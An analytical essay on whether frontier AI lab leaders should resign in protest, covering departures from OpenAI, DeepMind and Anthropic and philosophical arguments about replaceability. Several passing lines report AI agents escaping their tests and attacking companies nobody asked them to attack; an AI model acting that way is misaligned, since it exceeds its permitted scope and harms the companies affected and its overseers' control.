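Hassabis once tried to make DeepMind's caution depend less on who was running Google, as Sebastian Mallaby recounts in the biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026). When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, its founders obtained promises that the military would not use their technology and that an ethics board would oversee it. The board met in 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and never became a working check on Google. Within months, Musk helped found OpenAI as a rival.

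DeepMind's leaders then spent years asking for a legal structure that would give people outside Google a say over its most powerful AI. They argued that no single company should control such a technology. Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing. Cai describes the August reshuffle as another step in a long process by which Google has eroded the lab's independence.

This history counts against the idea that a careful person should stay to influence events. Hassabis stayed for 12 years after the sale, won a Nobel Prize and was more famous than almost anyone else at Google, and still couldn't get the oversight he wanted. It is difficult to identify what his presence prevented, at least on military work. When Google dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025, he co-wrote the post defending the change, which argued that democracies should lead in AI. He was still chief executive of DeepMind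 when Google signed the Pentagon deal.

Hassabis may have prevented other things. Reuters reported in 2025 that he worked against some projects that could have brought Alphabet new revenue or helped it in the AI race, though his allies at Google rejected the idea that he neglected the business. A leader's best work may be stopping bad ideas before they leave a meeting, which outsiders will rarely hear about. If Hassabis did a lot of this, the loss may become visible only when Google does something he would have blocked.

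An independent board would have made Hassabis's departure less risky. Kavukcuoglu would have had to satisfy the same board, whatever his own views, and Hassabis could have gone public if Google ignored it. Instead Kavukcuoglu answers to Pichai. A leader who might want to leave therefore has good reason to build these protections early, while investors or a buyer still need that leader. By the time DeepMind's leaders were asking for a new legal structure, Google already owned the company and could refuse.

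## What changed after people left AI labs

The case for quitting depends heavily on the chance that a leader's public exit would make governments or rival labs slow down. The closest thing to evidence is what happened after other people left AI labs, but almost none of them were running one. The most senior were a vice-president and a chief scientist, and several were researchers little known outside the field, so their departures provide little direct evidence of what a chief executive's exit would do.

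None of the seven most discussed exits, some by one person and some by a group, clearly caused a slowdown. Even if each had a 12% chance of causing one, the break-even figure in the earlier example, there would still be a 41% chance of seeing none (0.88⁷). The exits did change other things. An exit deserves the most credit for a change that came soon afterwards, that those leaving had asked for, and that the lab hadn't already been planning.

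### The exit that created a competitor

In December 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving. Several colleagues left too, including his sister Daniela, who had run safety and policy. The group founded Anthropic the next year because they wanted a lab that put more weight on safety. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it's better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

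OpenAI soon replaced some of the caution it had lost. In January 2021 it hired Jan Leike to lead its alignment work. He was a researcher from DeepMind who was at least as worried about AI as most of those who had left. But the company didn't slow down, and in November 2022 it released ChatGPT. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* a year later that OpenAI's leaders had hurried ChatGPT out after hearing rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot. Anthropic did have one, which it was holding back. If the report is right, people who left OpenAI because they wanted more caution ended up leading it to release ChatGPT sooner.

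Anthropic may also have made its rivals more careful. Three months after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI published similar rules, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic's example probably helped, though the testing organisation METR had also been urging every lab to adopt such rules.

By September 2026, Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race", according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), an essay arguing that the industry shouldn't police itself. No other departure from an AI lab has changed the field as much as the one that led to Anthropic, and people who have studied it for years still disagree about whether the change was for the better. Nearly all of the effect came from what the founders did after they left. The same would probably be true of a chief executive who resigned and then started another lab.

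### The team that was owed a fifth of the chips

In July 2023, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out within four years how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Leike and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led the team. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. If OpenAI's computing power grew fivefold over the four years, that amount would be only 4% of the total.

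Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in mid-May 2024. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Sam Altman six months earlier, left without criticizing the company and said he was confident it would build safe AI. Three days later, Leike made his departure a protest, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed.

OpenAI dissolved the team that week and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Within days, *Fortune* reported that the team had never come close to getting its promised 20%, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. So OpenAI had neglected its promise long before anyone resigned over it, and the resignations ended any chance that the team would get the chips. Leike probably didn't give up much influence by leaving, since he apparently hadn't had enough to get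 what OpenAI had publicly promised.

The row may have prompted one useful change, the safety and security committee that OpenAI's board formed on 28 May, 11 days after Leike's post. Altman sat on it at first but left in September, when the board made it an independent body with the power to delay releases. It can now veto decisions affecting safety. OpenAI may have wanted a committee anyway, since it also announced on 28 May that it had begun training its next frontier model. But it had just lost its two most prominent safety researchers and needed to reassure people.

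Leike joined Anthropic that day. In June, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that intends to build superintelligence as its first product. Both had worried about AI while at OpenAI and then strengthened its competitors, as others had in 2020.

### How former staff won the right to criticise OpenAI

The clearest success came in the same month, when Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and never to mention the promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had left in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly. He refused to sign, although he estimated that his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

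Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. Piper then published company documents, signed by him, that included the power to take shares. Within a week of her first article, OpenAI had told former employees that it was releasing them from the promise and wouldn't take anyone's shares.

The disclosures worked partly because Piper had documents, so nobody had to take a former employee's word. OpenAI could also fix the problem with a memo, without falling behind in the race. Current employees had a selfish reason to be angry, because the same terms would apply to their own shares when they left. Someone who resigns to demand a slowdown has none of these advantages, because the danger is a forecast, the remedy is very expensive, and employees' shares will probably lose value if the lab agrees.

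The reversal also made later criticism less risky. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked labs in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, to let staff raise concerns in public. The next year, California passed a law that protects people at large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. Many others had pushed for that law, but legislators could point to the silenced employees as an unusually simple example of why it might be needed.

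### Warnings without a demand

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in the spring of 2023, aged 75. After a *New York Times* article implied that he had left to criticise Google, he wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect Google. He added that the company had acted very responsibly. Google released a new language model, PaLM 2, nine days after the article appeared.

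Hinton was trying to influence the public. By the end of May he had signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, along with Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. But in those months millions of people also tried ChatGPT for the first time, and tens of thousands signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, so nobody can separate Hinton's contribution from the rest. It was probably larger than that of most researchers who quit, because he was already famous and has kept speaking publicly for more than three years.

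Steven Adler was much less famous. He worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, left in November 2024, and announced his departure in January 2025, saying that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development. He argued that even if a lab wanted to be responsible, rivals could cut corners to catch up. OpenAI kept releasing models. In April it revised its safety rules to let it relax its own requirements if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, which is more or less the behaviour Adler had warned about.

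That same month, Adler and about a dozen other former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, opposing the company's plan to free its business from the nonprofit's control. In May, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had far more power over this decision than any former employee, so the brief helped a little at most. Still, it shows that people can keep influencing a lab after they leave, particularly if a court or an official is already examining the lab.

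Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026. He wrote in a letter that the world was "in peril" from AI, bioweapons and other crises, and that he had seen how hard it is to let one's values govern one's actions. He said he might study poetry. Fifteen days later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The company had begun rewriting that policy long before he left, so his exit didn't cause the change, but it didn't lead the company to reconsider either. He hadn't asked Anthropic to do anything in particular, and readers could take his letter as a comment on AI, on Anthropic or on his own life.

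### Why Jacob Coxon was harder to ignore

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, seven months after Sharma. He was 27 and worked on pre-training, not safety. According to CTV News, he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, but only the last few months at Anthropic, which he had considered the more cautious of the two. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that he left two months before he would have received his stock options.

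Coxon criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff had, but they believed that no rival would act as responsibly, so they felt they had to get there first. So Coxon left because of the company version of the replacement argument. He thought Anthropic's efforts were genuine, but that no company could safely build superhuman AI without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

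The resignations drew a lot of attention. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal technology blog, compared the view counts of three resignation posts on X.

| Who resigned | From | When | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | 6 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | about 1 million |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | 169 million in five days |

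The message can't explain the difference, because Leike and others had said similar things. The fears weren't new to people who followed the field, either. Nolan points out that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Coxon had better timing, since AI agents had broken out of their tests and into real companies that summer. He had also prepared well by giving the *Wall Street Journal* an interview, which it published 18 minutes before he posted.

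paddo thinks the replies mattered most, and this seems right. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who lead research teams at Anthropic, both confirmed much of what Coxon had said about the danger. Marks and a third researcher, Joe Benton, called his account "broadly accurate". After earlier resignations, colleagues had mostly kept quiet. According to paddo, Mowshowitz called what happened this time a preference cascade, in which people who have been hiding the same opinion start to voice it as they see others do so.

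In a cascade, one person can determine whether anyone else speaks. Suppose five researchers are equally afraid. The first will speak whatever happens, the second only after one other person has spoken, the third after two, and so on. If the first speaks, all five eventually will. If the first resigns quietly, the other four stay at the lab and say nothing, though they are still afraid. An outsider might take their silence to mean that they aren't worried.

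paddo also lists Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among those who responded to Coxon with agreement. But Pachocki had published his call for "extreme caution" on the Sunday, two days before Coxon resigned. The July letter from lab employees and OpenAI's two-week halt in training came earlier still. Coxon joined a movement that had already begun, which makes it harder to say what he added to it.

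### What followed by December

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after Coxon resigned, and told CNN the next day, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In the essay, he says he had changed his mind over the previous few months, and gives two reasons other than the resignation: AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked companies that nobody had asked them to attack. He had also signed the July letter, and had probably been working on the plan before Coxon left. But the resignation may have hastened it, and a chief executive has some reason not to credit a critic who has just resigned.

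Coxon and Amodei disagree about the remedy. Coxon wrote that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in his second essay, at the end of November, he still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". paddo concluded in September that the chief executive's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing".

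This now looks too harsh. By the end of November, Anthropic had let in outside evaluators and, as Lotz reported, delayed its next model. Both steps had downsides for the company, but neither is a ban, and there is no good evidence that Anthropic would have decided differently if Coxon had stayed. OpenAI's September pause and its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra have more obvious causes, since both followed problems with its own models. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had been training a significantly more powerful model since 28 August.

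Politicians responded faster than the labs. Huamani's *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Vermont senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon the next day and promised a bill. Sanders and Texas congressman Greg Casar unveiled it on 23 September. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules. Developers would have to submit their plans before building a model and get the department's approval before releasing it to the public. Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison in some cases.

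Sanders had been drafting the bill before the resignation, so Coxon can't have inspired it, though he may have made it easier for others to support it in public. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, and President Trump had told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Even the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants the two countries' leaders to end the race by agreement, praised Sanders and Casar without endorsing their ban.

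*Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) makes a bolder claim. It credits Coxon with bringing together the senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune behind a safety-testing bill that would let regulators block models that create a catastrophic risk. The article appeared four days after the resignation, and senators who disagree about AI seldom negotiate a bill that quickly, so Coxon may have helped them publicise one they had largely settled. Cruz did call the thread "scary as hell", according to paddo.

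The speaker of New York's city council, Julie Menin, also asked Coxon to testify on 5 October, alongside representatives of the big AI companies, while the council considered a package of AI bills. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Menin had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward. A month earlier, few council members would have known his name. But at the end of November, Amodei was still publishing an outline of what federal legislation might contain, so the alarm had not yet led to a national law.

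### The changes sorted by kind

| Kind of effect | What changed | Did an exit cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lab policy | OpenAI released former staff from their promise of silence | Almost certainly |
| Lab policy | OpenAI's board formed a safety committee | Plausibly |
| Lab policy | Anthropic let in outside evaluators | Perhaps it sped up the decision |
| Staffing | OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team | Mostly, though the team was already short of chips |
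| Rival firms | Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence entered the race | Yes |
| Rival firms | OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted rules like Anthropic's | Plausibly |
| Public opinion | Hinton and Coxon reached huge audiences | Yes, but nobody knows how many minds they changed |
| Law | California protected whistleblowers at AI developers | Plausibly, along with much else |
| Law | Sanders and Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence | No, but Coxon may have won it support |

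The change in lab policy that an exit most clearly caused barely slowed the lab. Where a change did slow a lab down, as with Anthropic's six-week delay, the link to any resignation is weak. The largest effect in the table is on rival firms, and it came from people who left one lab and built another. They added competitors to the race, which a leader who quits over safety presumably would not want.

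### Who is left behind

Resignations also change the lab itself through a selection effect. When the most worried people leave, the remaining staff are less worried on average, even if nobody has changed their mind.

Suppose 30% of a lab's employees are seriously worried. Each year 20% of the worried employees leave, but only 5% of the others do. The lab replaces everyone who leaves, and 30% of the new hires are worried too. The worried share of the staff still falls to 27% after one year and 18% after five, even though the lab hasn't tried to push anyone out or to hire unconcerned people.

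There is some evidence that this happened at OpenAI. Kokotajlo told *Fortune* in August 2024 that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of very advanced AI, and that only about 16 were left. He described people "individually giving up" rather than an organised walkout. Many of them went to Anthropic. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. People may have moved for money or because they liked the product, but Anthropic's reputation for safety was surely part of the reason.

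The July 2026 letter fits the same explanation, since Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely as OpenAI's to sign it. Coxon, who had worked at both, also thought OpenAI's staff took the danger less seriously. But OpenAI had grown from about 770 employees in late 2023 to more than 10,000, judging by the share who signed. After that much growth, hiring choices will have affected the mix of attitudes among its staff far more than the loss of a few dozen safety researchers. Amodei had also signed the letter, which must have made signing feel safer for his employees.

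Worried researchers who leave one frontier lab for another can continue their research, but they can no longer object from inside the lab they left. This could do more harm than good, because one careless lab may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and an extra safety researcher probably does more good as the third at a careless lab than as the three-hundredth at a careful one. However, the careless lab may not give its third safety researcher any chips to run experiments on.

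So far, Anthropic shows little sign of having lost the employees who worry about AI risk. Hubinger stayed after saying publicly that AI might well kill everyone, and Marks said that concern rises with seniority. A chief executive's departure would have a much larger and less predictable effect. People who had joined because of that leader might also leave, and the board would then be choosing a successor for a lab whose staff were less worried.

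### When leaving and speaking help each other

The economist Albert Hirschman described this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). He had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though they competed with lorries. The customers who cared most about service had switched to lorries, so the railways lost the people who would have complained loudest, and public money made up for the lost fares.

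The option of exit can strengthen voice, because a complaint carries more weight when the person making it might leave. If a lab's leaders know their best researchers would never quit, they can ignore complaints. The threat to leave is strongest before anyone carries it out, which is an argument for telling the board privately first and saying what would change one's mind.

Hirschman also saw that some exits are incomplete. A customer who switches toothpaste brands can forget about the old one, but someone who resigns from a government over a war still lives in the country that is fighting it. A researcher who leaves a frontier lab is in the same position, because leaving gives no protection from what the lab builds. Hirschman thought that in such cases the choice is between speaking from inside and speaking from outside. That makes a silent exit the worst option for someone who wants to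 prevent a catastrophe, because it gives up the chance to speak from inside without using the chance to speak from outside.

Hirschman returned to the subject in a 1993 article about East Germany. For decades, the most discontented people had fled to the West or been expelled there by the government, which left the opposition at home weak. In 1989, tens of thousands escaped through Hungary in full view, and seeing them leave brought those who remained into the streets. Some of the crowds chanted that they were staying. Because the departures were public, people who had been grumbling in private learned how many others felt the same.

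Coxon's resignation worked in a similar way, on a far smaller scale. Critics could not accuse him of protecting his salary, but they could say he had hardly been at Anthropic long enough to know it. Hubinger and Marks made up for this because they knew the company well, and his resignation helped answer any objection that they were still taking its money. Sharma resigned without such support, and few people outside the field remembered it by the summer. Coxon seems to have understood the value of that support, because he asked researchers to "call for different conditions", which they could do without leaving.

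A chief executive who resigned in protest would therefore benefit from having respected colleagues stay and confirm the warning. Taking the entire safety team along would look more dramatic but probably achieve less, since nobody left inside could confirm it. The leader would also need to explain why they left when they had the power to order a pause, a question Coxon did not face.

### The physicist who left the bomb project

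Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in early 1944. He thought building a nuclear weapon was wrong, but he feared Germany would build one first and believed only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, so he asked to leave.

The project didn't slow down, and the United States tested a bomb the following July. Rotblat could hardly have changed this, because the authorities let him leave on condition that he kept his reason secret from his colleagues. He let his colleagues believe he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his departure gave nobody else a reason to reconsider.

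Rotblat gained his influence later, from outside the Manhattan Project. He helped launch Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein's 1955 manifesto against nuclear war, and from 1957 he helped run the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. Participants credit those meetings with helping to prepare the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. He shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash in 1995, 51 years after he resigned. Someone who leaves an AI lab expecting very powerful AI within a few years would have much less time to build similar influence.

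The behaviour of Rotblat's colleagues may be more instructive than his own. Many of them had also joined because of the race with Germany, but they carried on after it ended. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat recalled that some were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or were afraid that leaving would hurt their careers. Today's lab leaders say they would slow down if their rivals did. They may well mean it, but they could also find new reasons to continue, as the scientists at Los Alamos did.

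### Officials who stayed to be effective

Protest resignations are rare in government too, at least in the United States. In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck found that of 389 senior federal officials who resigned during the first seven decades of the twentieth century, only 34 (about 9%) publicly objected to anything as they left. Those who did rarely held high office again. In Britain, by contrast, ministers who resign usually keep their seats in Parliament, where they can keep attacking the policy they resigned over, and they quite often return to government.

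A public platform isn't always enough to change a decision. Robin Cook, a former British foreign secretary, resigned from the cabinet over Iraq in March 2003, and his speech received a rare standing ovation in the House of Commons. The invasion began three days later. As at the labs, an objection made just before a large and expensive undertaking begins has little chance of stopping it.

In a 1968 essay for *The Atlantic*, *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, James Thomson, an East Asia specialist who worked at the State Department and the White House, explained why so few officials resigned over the war. Many had doubts but fell into what he called the "effectiveness trap". They kept quiet in meetings and gave way on one decision so that their superiors would listen to them on the next. Since there was always a next decision, they kept putting off using the influence they were saving.

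He also described how the government made dissenters harmless by giving them a part to play. When Bill Moyers, a well-known doubter, arrived at a meeting, President Johnson would greet him as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". The bombing continued, while the dissenter felt he had done his duty and the others felt they had heard both sides. A lab that is proud of employing people who think its product may kill everyone risks making them harmless in a similar way. Hubinger has avoided at least part of this problem by voicing his fears in public.

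Thomson thought that American officials found it easy to justify staying because, unlike British ministers, they had no seat in Parliament to return to. That justification doesn't really work for the heads of frontier labs. They are rich, reporters would print whatever they said when they left, and their companies could not now hold them to silence as OpenAI once tried to hold its staff. Thomson himself left for a post at Harvard in 1966. By the time his essay appeared, in April 1968, the United States had about half a million troops in Vietnam.

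## Whether "someone else would do it" is a moral excuse

Suppose the leader of a lab is right that if they resigned, the board would appoint someone less careful, a catastrophe would become more likely, and no government or rival would slow down in response. The leader could still wonder whether it is all right to build something that might kill everyone because somebody else would otherwise build it.

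### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams described the best-known case of this kind in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and their small children are suffering as a result. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on whatever George does, and that the post would otherwise go to someone who would pursue the research more zealously. He admits that he is helping George partly because this other man alarms him.

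This is the replacement argument applied to one person in a junior post. A utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall, would tell George to take the job, since his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Utilitarians also hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, which Williams called negative responsibility. On this view, if George refuses, he is responsible for the extra weapons that the other chemist develops.

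Williams thought that George would be wrong to take the job, but he didn't offer the case as a simple counterexample to utilitarianism. He paired it with a second case, in which a botanist called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot 20 local people as a warning to protesters. The captain offers to free 19 of them if Jim shoots one. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all 20. A utilitarian would tell Jim to shoot, and Williams thought that this was "probably right". He objected that utilitarians find both answers obvious and reach them without giving any weight to whose act it would be.

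Williams used "integrity" to mean the connection between what people do and the commitments around which they have built their lives. George's opposition to these weapons is such a commitment. A utilitarian counts it as one preference among many, which George should set aside whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce more good overall. On this view, George should make weapons if a zealous rival applies for the job but refuse if the rival drops out, so what he does with his life depends on what the rival wants. Williams called this demand "an attack on his integrity".

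A utilitarian could reply that George's distress counts too, and might be bad enough to justify refusing. Williams thought this missed the point. George would feel distressed because he believes the work is wrong. If he came to see his distress as only an unpleasant feeling, it would weigh very little against the harm the other chemist might do.

Integrity could give the head of a lab a reason to stay or a reason to resign. Demis Hassabis has worked towards human-level AI all his life, so for someone like him, resigning might break more with his deepest commitments than staying would. A leader who believes that nobody should build such systems is more like George, and has a reason to leave even if the successor will certainly be worse. Two leaders facing the same facts could therefore be right to make different choices.

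Williams admitted that his examples leave things out, and both omissions he mentioned matter here. George can only accept or refuse, but the head of a lab can also pause the work, warn the public, or try to change who would come next. A 2021 Stanford University report on foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many uses, has a passage headed "When not to build". Considering only a choice between a careful builder and a careless one leaves out that question.

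In the examples, the danger also exists before the person arrives. Jim came across the soldiers by accident. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei all helped found labs that are now in the race, so they are partly responsible for the competition they face. That doesn't settle what would be best now, but it makes it harder for them to present themselves as bystanders like Jim.

Williams also considered whether George might set a bad precedent, and decided he was too obscure for it to matter. How much a precedent matters depends on how public the act is and on the standing of the person who does it. A frontier lab's chief executive has far more standing than George, and other people may well conclude that the work is acceptable if someone so worried about it is willing to do it.

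Williams held firmly that replacements are responsible for their own choices. If Jim refused and the captain told him, "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying. Jim's refusal would lead to the killings, but it wouldn't make Pedro shoot. In the same way, a leader who resigns doesn't make the successor skip a safety test. A careless rival makes one of a careful lab's options worse, but the lab still has a choice.

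### When it really makes no difference

Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, was much more willing to judge by consequences. *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (Glover, 1975) examines a family of excuses that includes "if I don't do it, someone else will". Glover thought this excuse very hard to challenge, even though most people don't take it very seriously from a weapons scientist. He thought it especially hard to challenge for anyone who believes moral decisions should depend mainly on consequences.

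He accepted that an act that really makes no difference isn't wrong, according to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the essay. But he limited the excuse by showing how often people underestimate the difference they make. Someone under what he called a size illusion sees, correctly, that their donation won't end a famine, and concludes that it won't make a significant difference to anyone, although it might save a life. A lab's leader makes the same mistake by concluding from "we can't stop the race" that "a pause by us would be pointless".

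Glover's best-known example concerns harms too small to notice. A hundred villagers each have a plate of 100 beans for lunch, and 100 bandits each take one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but together the bandits take all 10,000. Glover thought that each bandit was responsible for a hundredth of the harm, or one villager's whole lunch. By the same principle, if five equally reckless labs together add 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, each is responsible for 2 points, even if nobody could detect what any one of them added.

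This answers people who say their share is tiny, but it doesn't answer the replacement argument. If a bandit stays home and a reserve bandit takes his place, the villagers are just as hungry. So for someone who judges acts only by their consequences, the excuse holds unless the act has some other effect.

Glover thought that an act that seems to make no difference often makes one indirectly. An election has a sharp threshold, so extra votes for a candidate who already has a majority don't change the result. But a vote for a losing party can still matter, because support tends to spiral. As a party loses votes, it looks less worth voting for, and it loses more. Suppose a slowdown needs four labs and only two are willing. A third lab that stops won't bring about the slowdown directly, but it could make the fourth more likely to join. Glover also thought that acts of moral independence weaken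 social pressure on other people. Jacob Coxon's resignation, for example, made it easier for his colleagues at Anthropic to speak.

He was less impressed by people who ask, "What if everyone did it?" The answer depends on how they describe the act, and more than one description could fit the same training run. The result could be terrible if everyone builds dangerous AI, but it might be better than the current situation if everyone builds it only when they would do so more carefully than their replacement.

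Glover also worried that if the public came to believe that harmless-seeming wrongs were allowed, people would use the excuse to justify terrible things on very weak evidence. According to Pomona College, one solution he discussed was to keep the principle secret from most people. Frontier labs can't keep it secret, since Anthropic has already published a version of the argument in its safety policy. Less careful companies can copy that argument, whatever good it does in Anthropic's policy.

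### Schindler, Engels and the harmful job

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, William MacAskill (2013) examines when it is good to take a job that other people consider immoral. He focuses mainly on people who take well-paid jobs at objectionable companies so they can give the money away. He ranks careers by how good they are from an altruistic point of view, and says explicitly that he isn't asking what anyone is obliged to do. The paper alone therefore doesn't show that a lab leader must stay.

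MacAskill compares an altruistic engineer at an oil company to Jim, who shoots one person who would have died in any case and saves 19. The engineer might cause no more emissions than the person who would otherwise have the post, and she could donate most of her salary. Nobody would be worse off, and some people would be better off. People often object that such a job does harm, as a surgeon would by killing one patient and using the organs to save five others, but MacAskill thinks this comparison is wrong if somebody else would do the job anyway.

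Replacing someone can also change who gets hurt. A trader who speculates on wheat will harm different people than another trader would have. MacAskill compares a trader who does less harm overall than her replacement to someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. If she does at least as much harm, he thinks she must also achieve a much greater good. For example, he doesn't think that saving 101 civilians would justify an attack that foreseeably kills 100 others.

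The harm-based objection is weaker for a lab's leader when the harm is human extinction, because everyone alive is a possible victim and everyone gains if the leader makes extinction less likely. Lesser harms are more like the wheat trader's. If an AI agent escapes and breaks into a company, for example, that company might have been safe under a different leader.

MacAskill's main example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than a replacement would have, and MacAskill thinks that anyone who objects to harmful jobs has to explain why we admire him. The head of a leading AI lab is only partly comparable, because some of the good Schindler did came from making weapons inefficiently. A leader who trains some of the world's most capable models while protecting the public in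 other ways would have to show that this protection outweighs the harm from advancing AI.

MacAskill accepts for the sake of argument that George has a strong reason to refuse his job. But he thinks that many people have no deep commitment against the work they would be doing, and that others have one based on a mistake. If you oppose oil companies only because you want to prevent climate change, and you could prevent more of it by working for one, integrity should lead you to change your mind. He cites Friedrich Engels, a communist who hated working at a capitalist firm but did it to support Karl Marx.

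The Engels example works well for someone who cares only about the result, but less well for George, who may object to making chemical weapons as well as to their existence. Even if he could reduce the number of weapons by making a few, that wouldn't show he was wrong to object to making them. The same is true of a leader who thinks it wrong to gamble with other people's lives, however small the risk.

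### Advice for people tempted to do harm for good reasons

In June 2017, 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill had co-founded, published *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, a much more cautious article that he helped to write. It advises that, in the vast majority of cases, people should avoid careers whose direct effects are seriously harmful, even when the benefits seem to outweigh the harm.

The article gives five reasons. The work may violate people's rights, and better alternatives are often available. It may have hidden harms, such as damaging the worker's character or reputation, or making the job more acceptable to people who won't use it for good. People also tend to overestimate the benefits of what they want to do, and the article advises special caution when they would keep influence, money or status by doing it, as a chief executive would by staying.

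The remaining reason is uncertainty about morality itself. In a survey of 931 professional philosophers, only 23.6% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the view that only consequences matter in the end. Even someone fairly sure of this view should allow for the chance that it is wrong, and avoid acts that most other views condemn.

80,000 Hours allows exceptions if the benefits are large enough. Its rough impression is that many people would accept a serious harm for benefits about 100 times as large. Those who care mostly about consequences might accept 10 times, and stricter people might want more than 1,000. If the harm is only a side effect, benefits of two to five times the harm might be enough.

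In the earlier example, the lab's safety work lowers the risk by 3 points and its part in the race raises it by 2, so the benefit is only 1.5 times the harm. That is too little even if the harm is only a side effect. If the safety work lowered the risk by 8 points, the ratio would be 4, and the lab might pass.

The excuse could still fail for lack of consent. When the benefits are less than 100 times the harms, 80,000 Hours advises people to check whether those made worse off have consented, and says it's probably best not to go ahead if they haven't. Nobody has asked the public whether it accepts the risk from frontier AI. But these are rules of thumb for someone choosing a job, and the charity covers work at leading AI labs in a separate analysis. A sitting chief executive, unlike someone who never joined, also has to consider the harm that leaving might do.

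### If we don't sell them the weapons

Governments that sell arms to brutal regimes have used the replacement argument for decades. In 2014, police in Hong Kong used British tear gas against pro-democracy protesters. Philip Hammond, then the British foreign secretary, called this "a rather immaterial point" because the police could have bought the gas from the United States.

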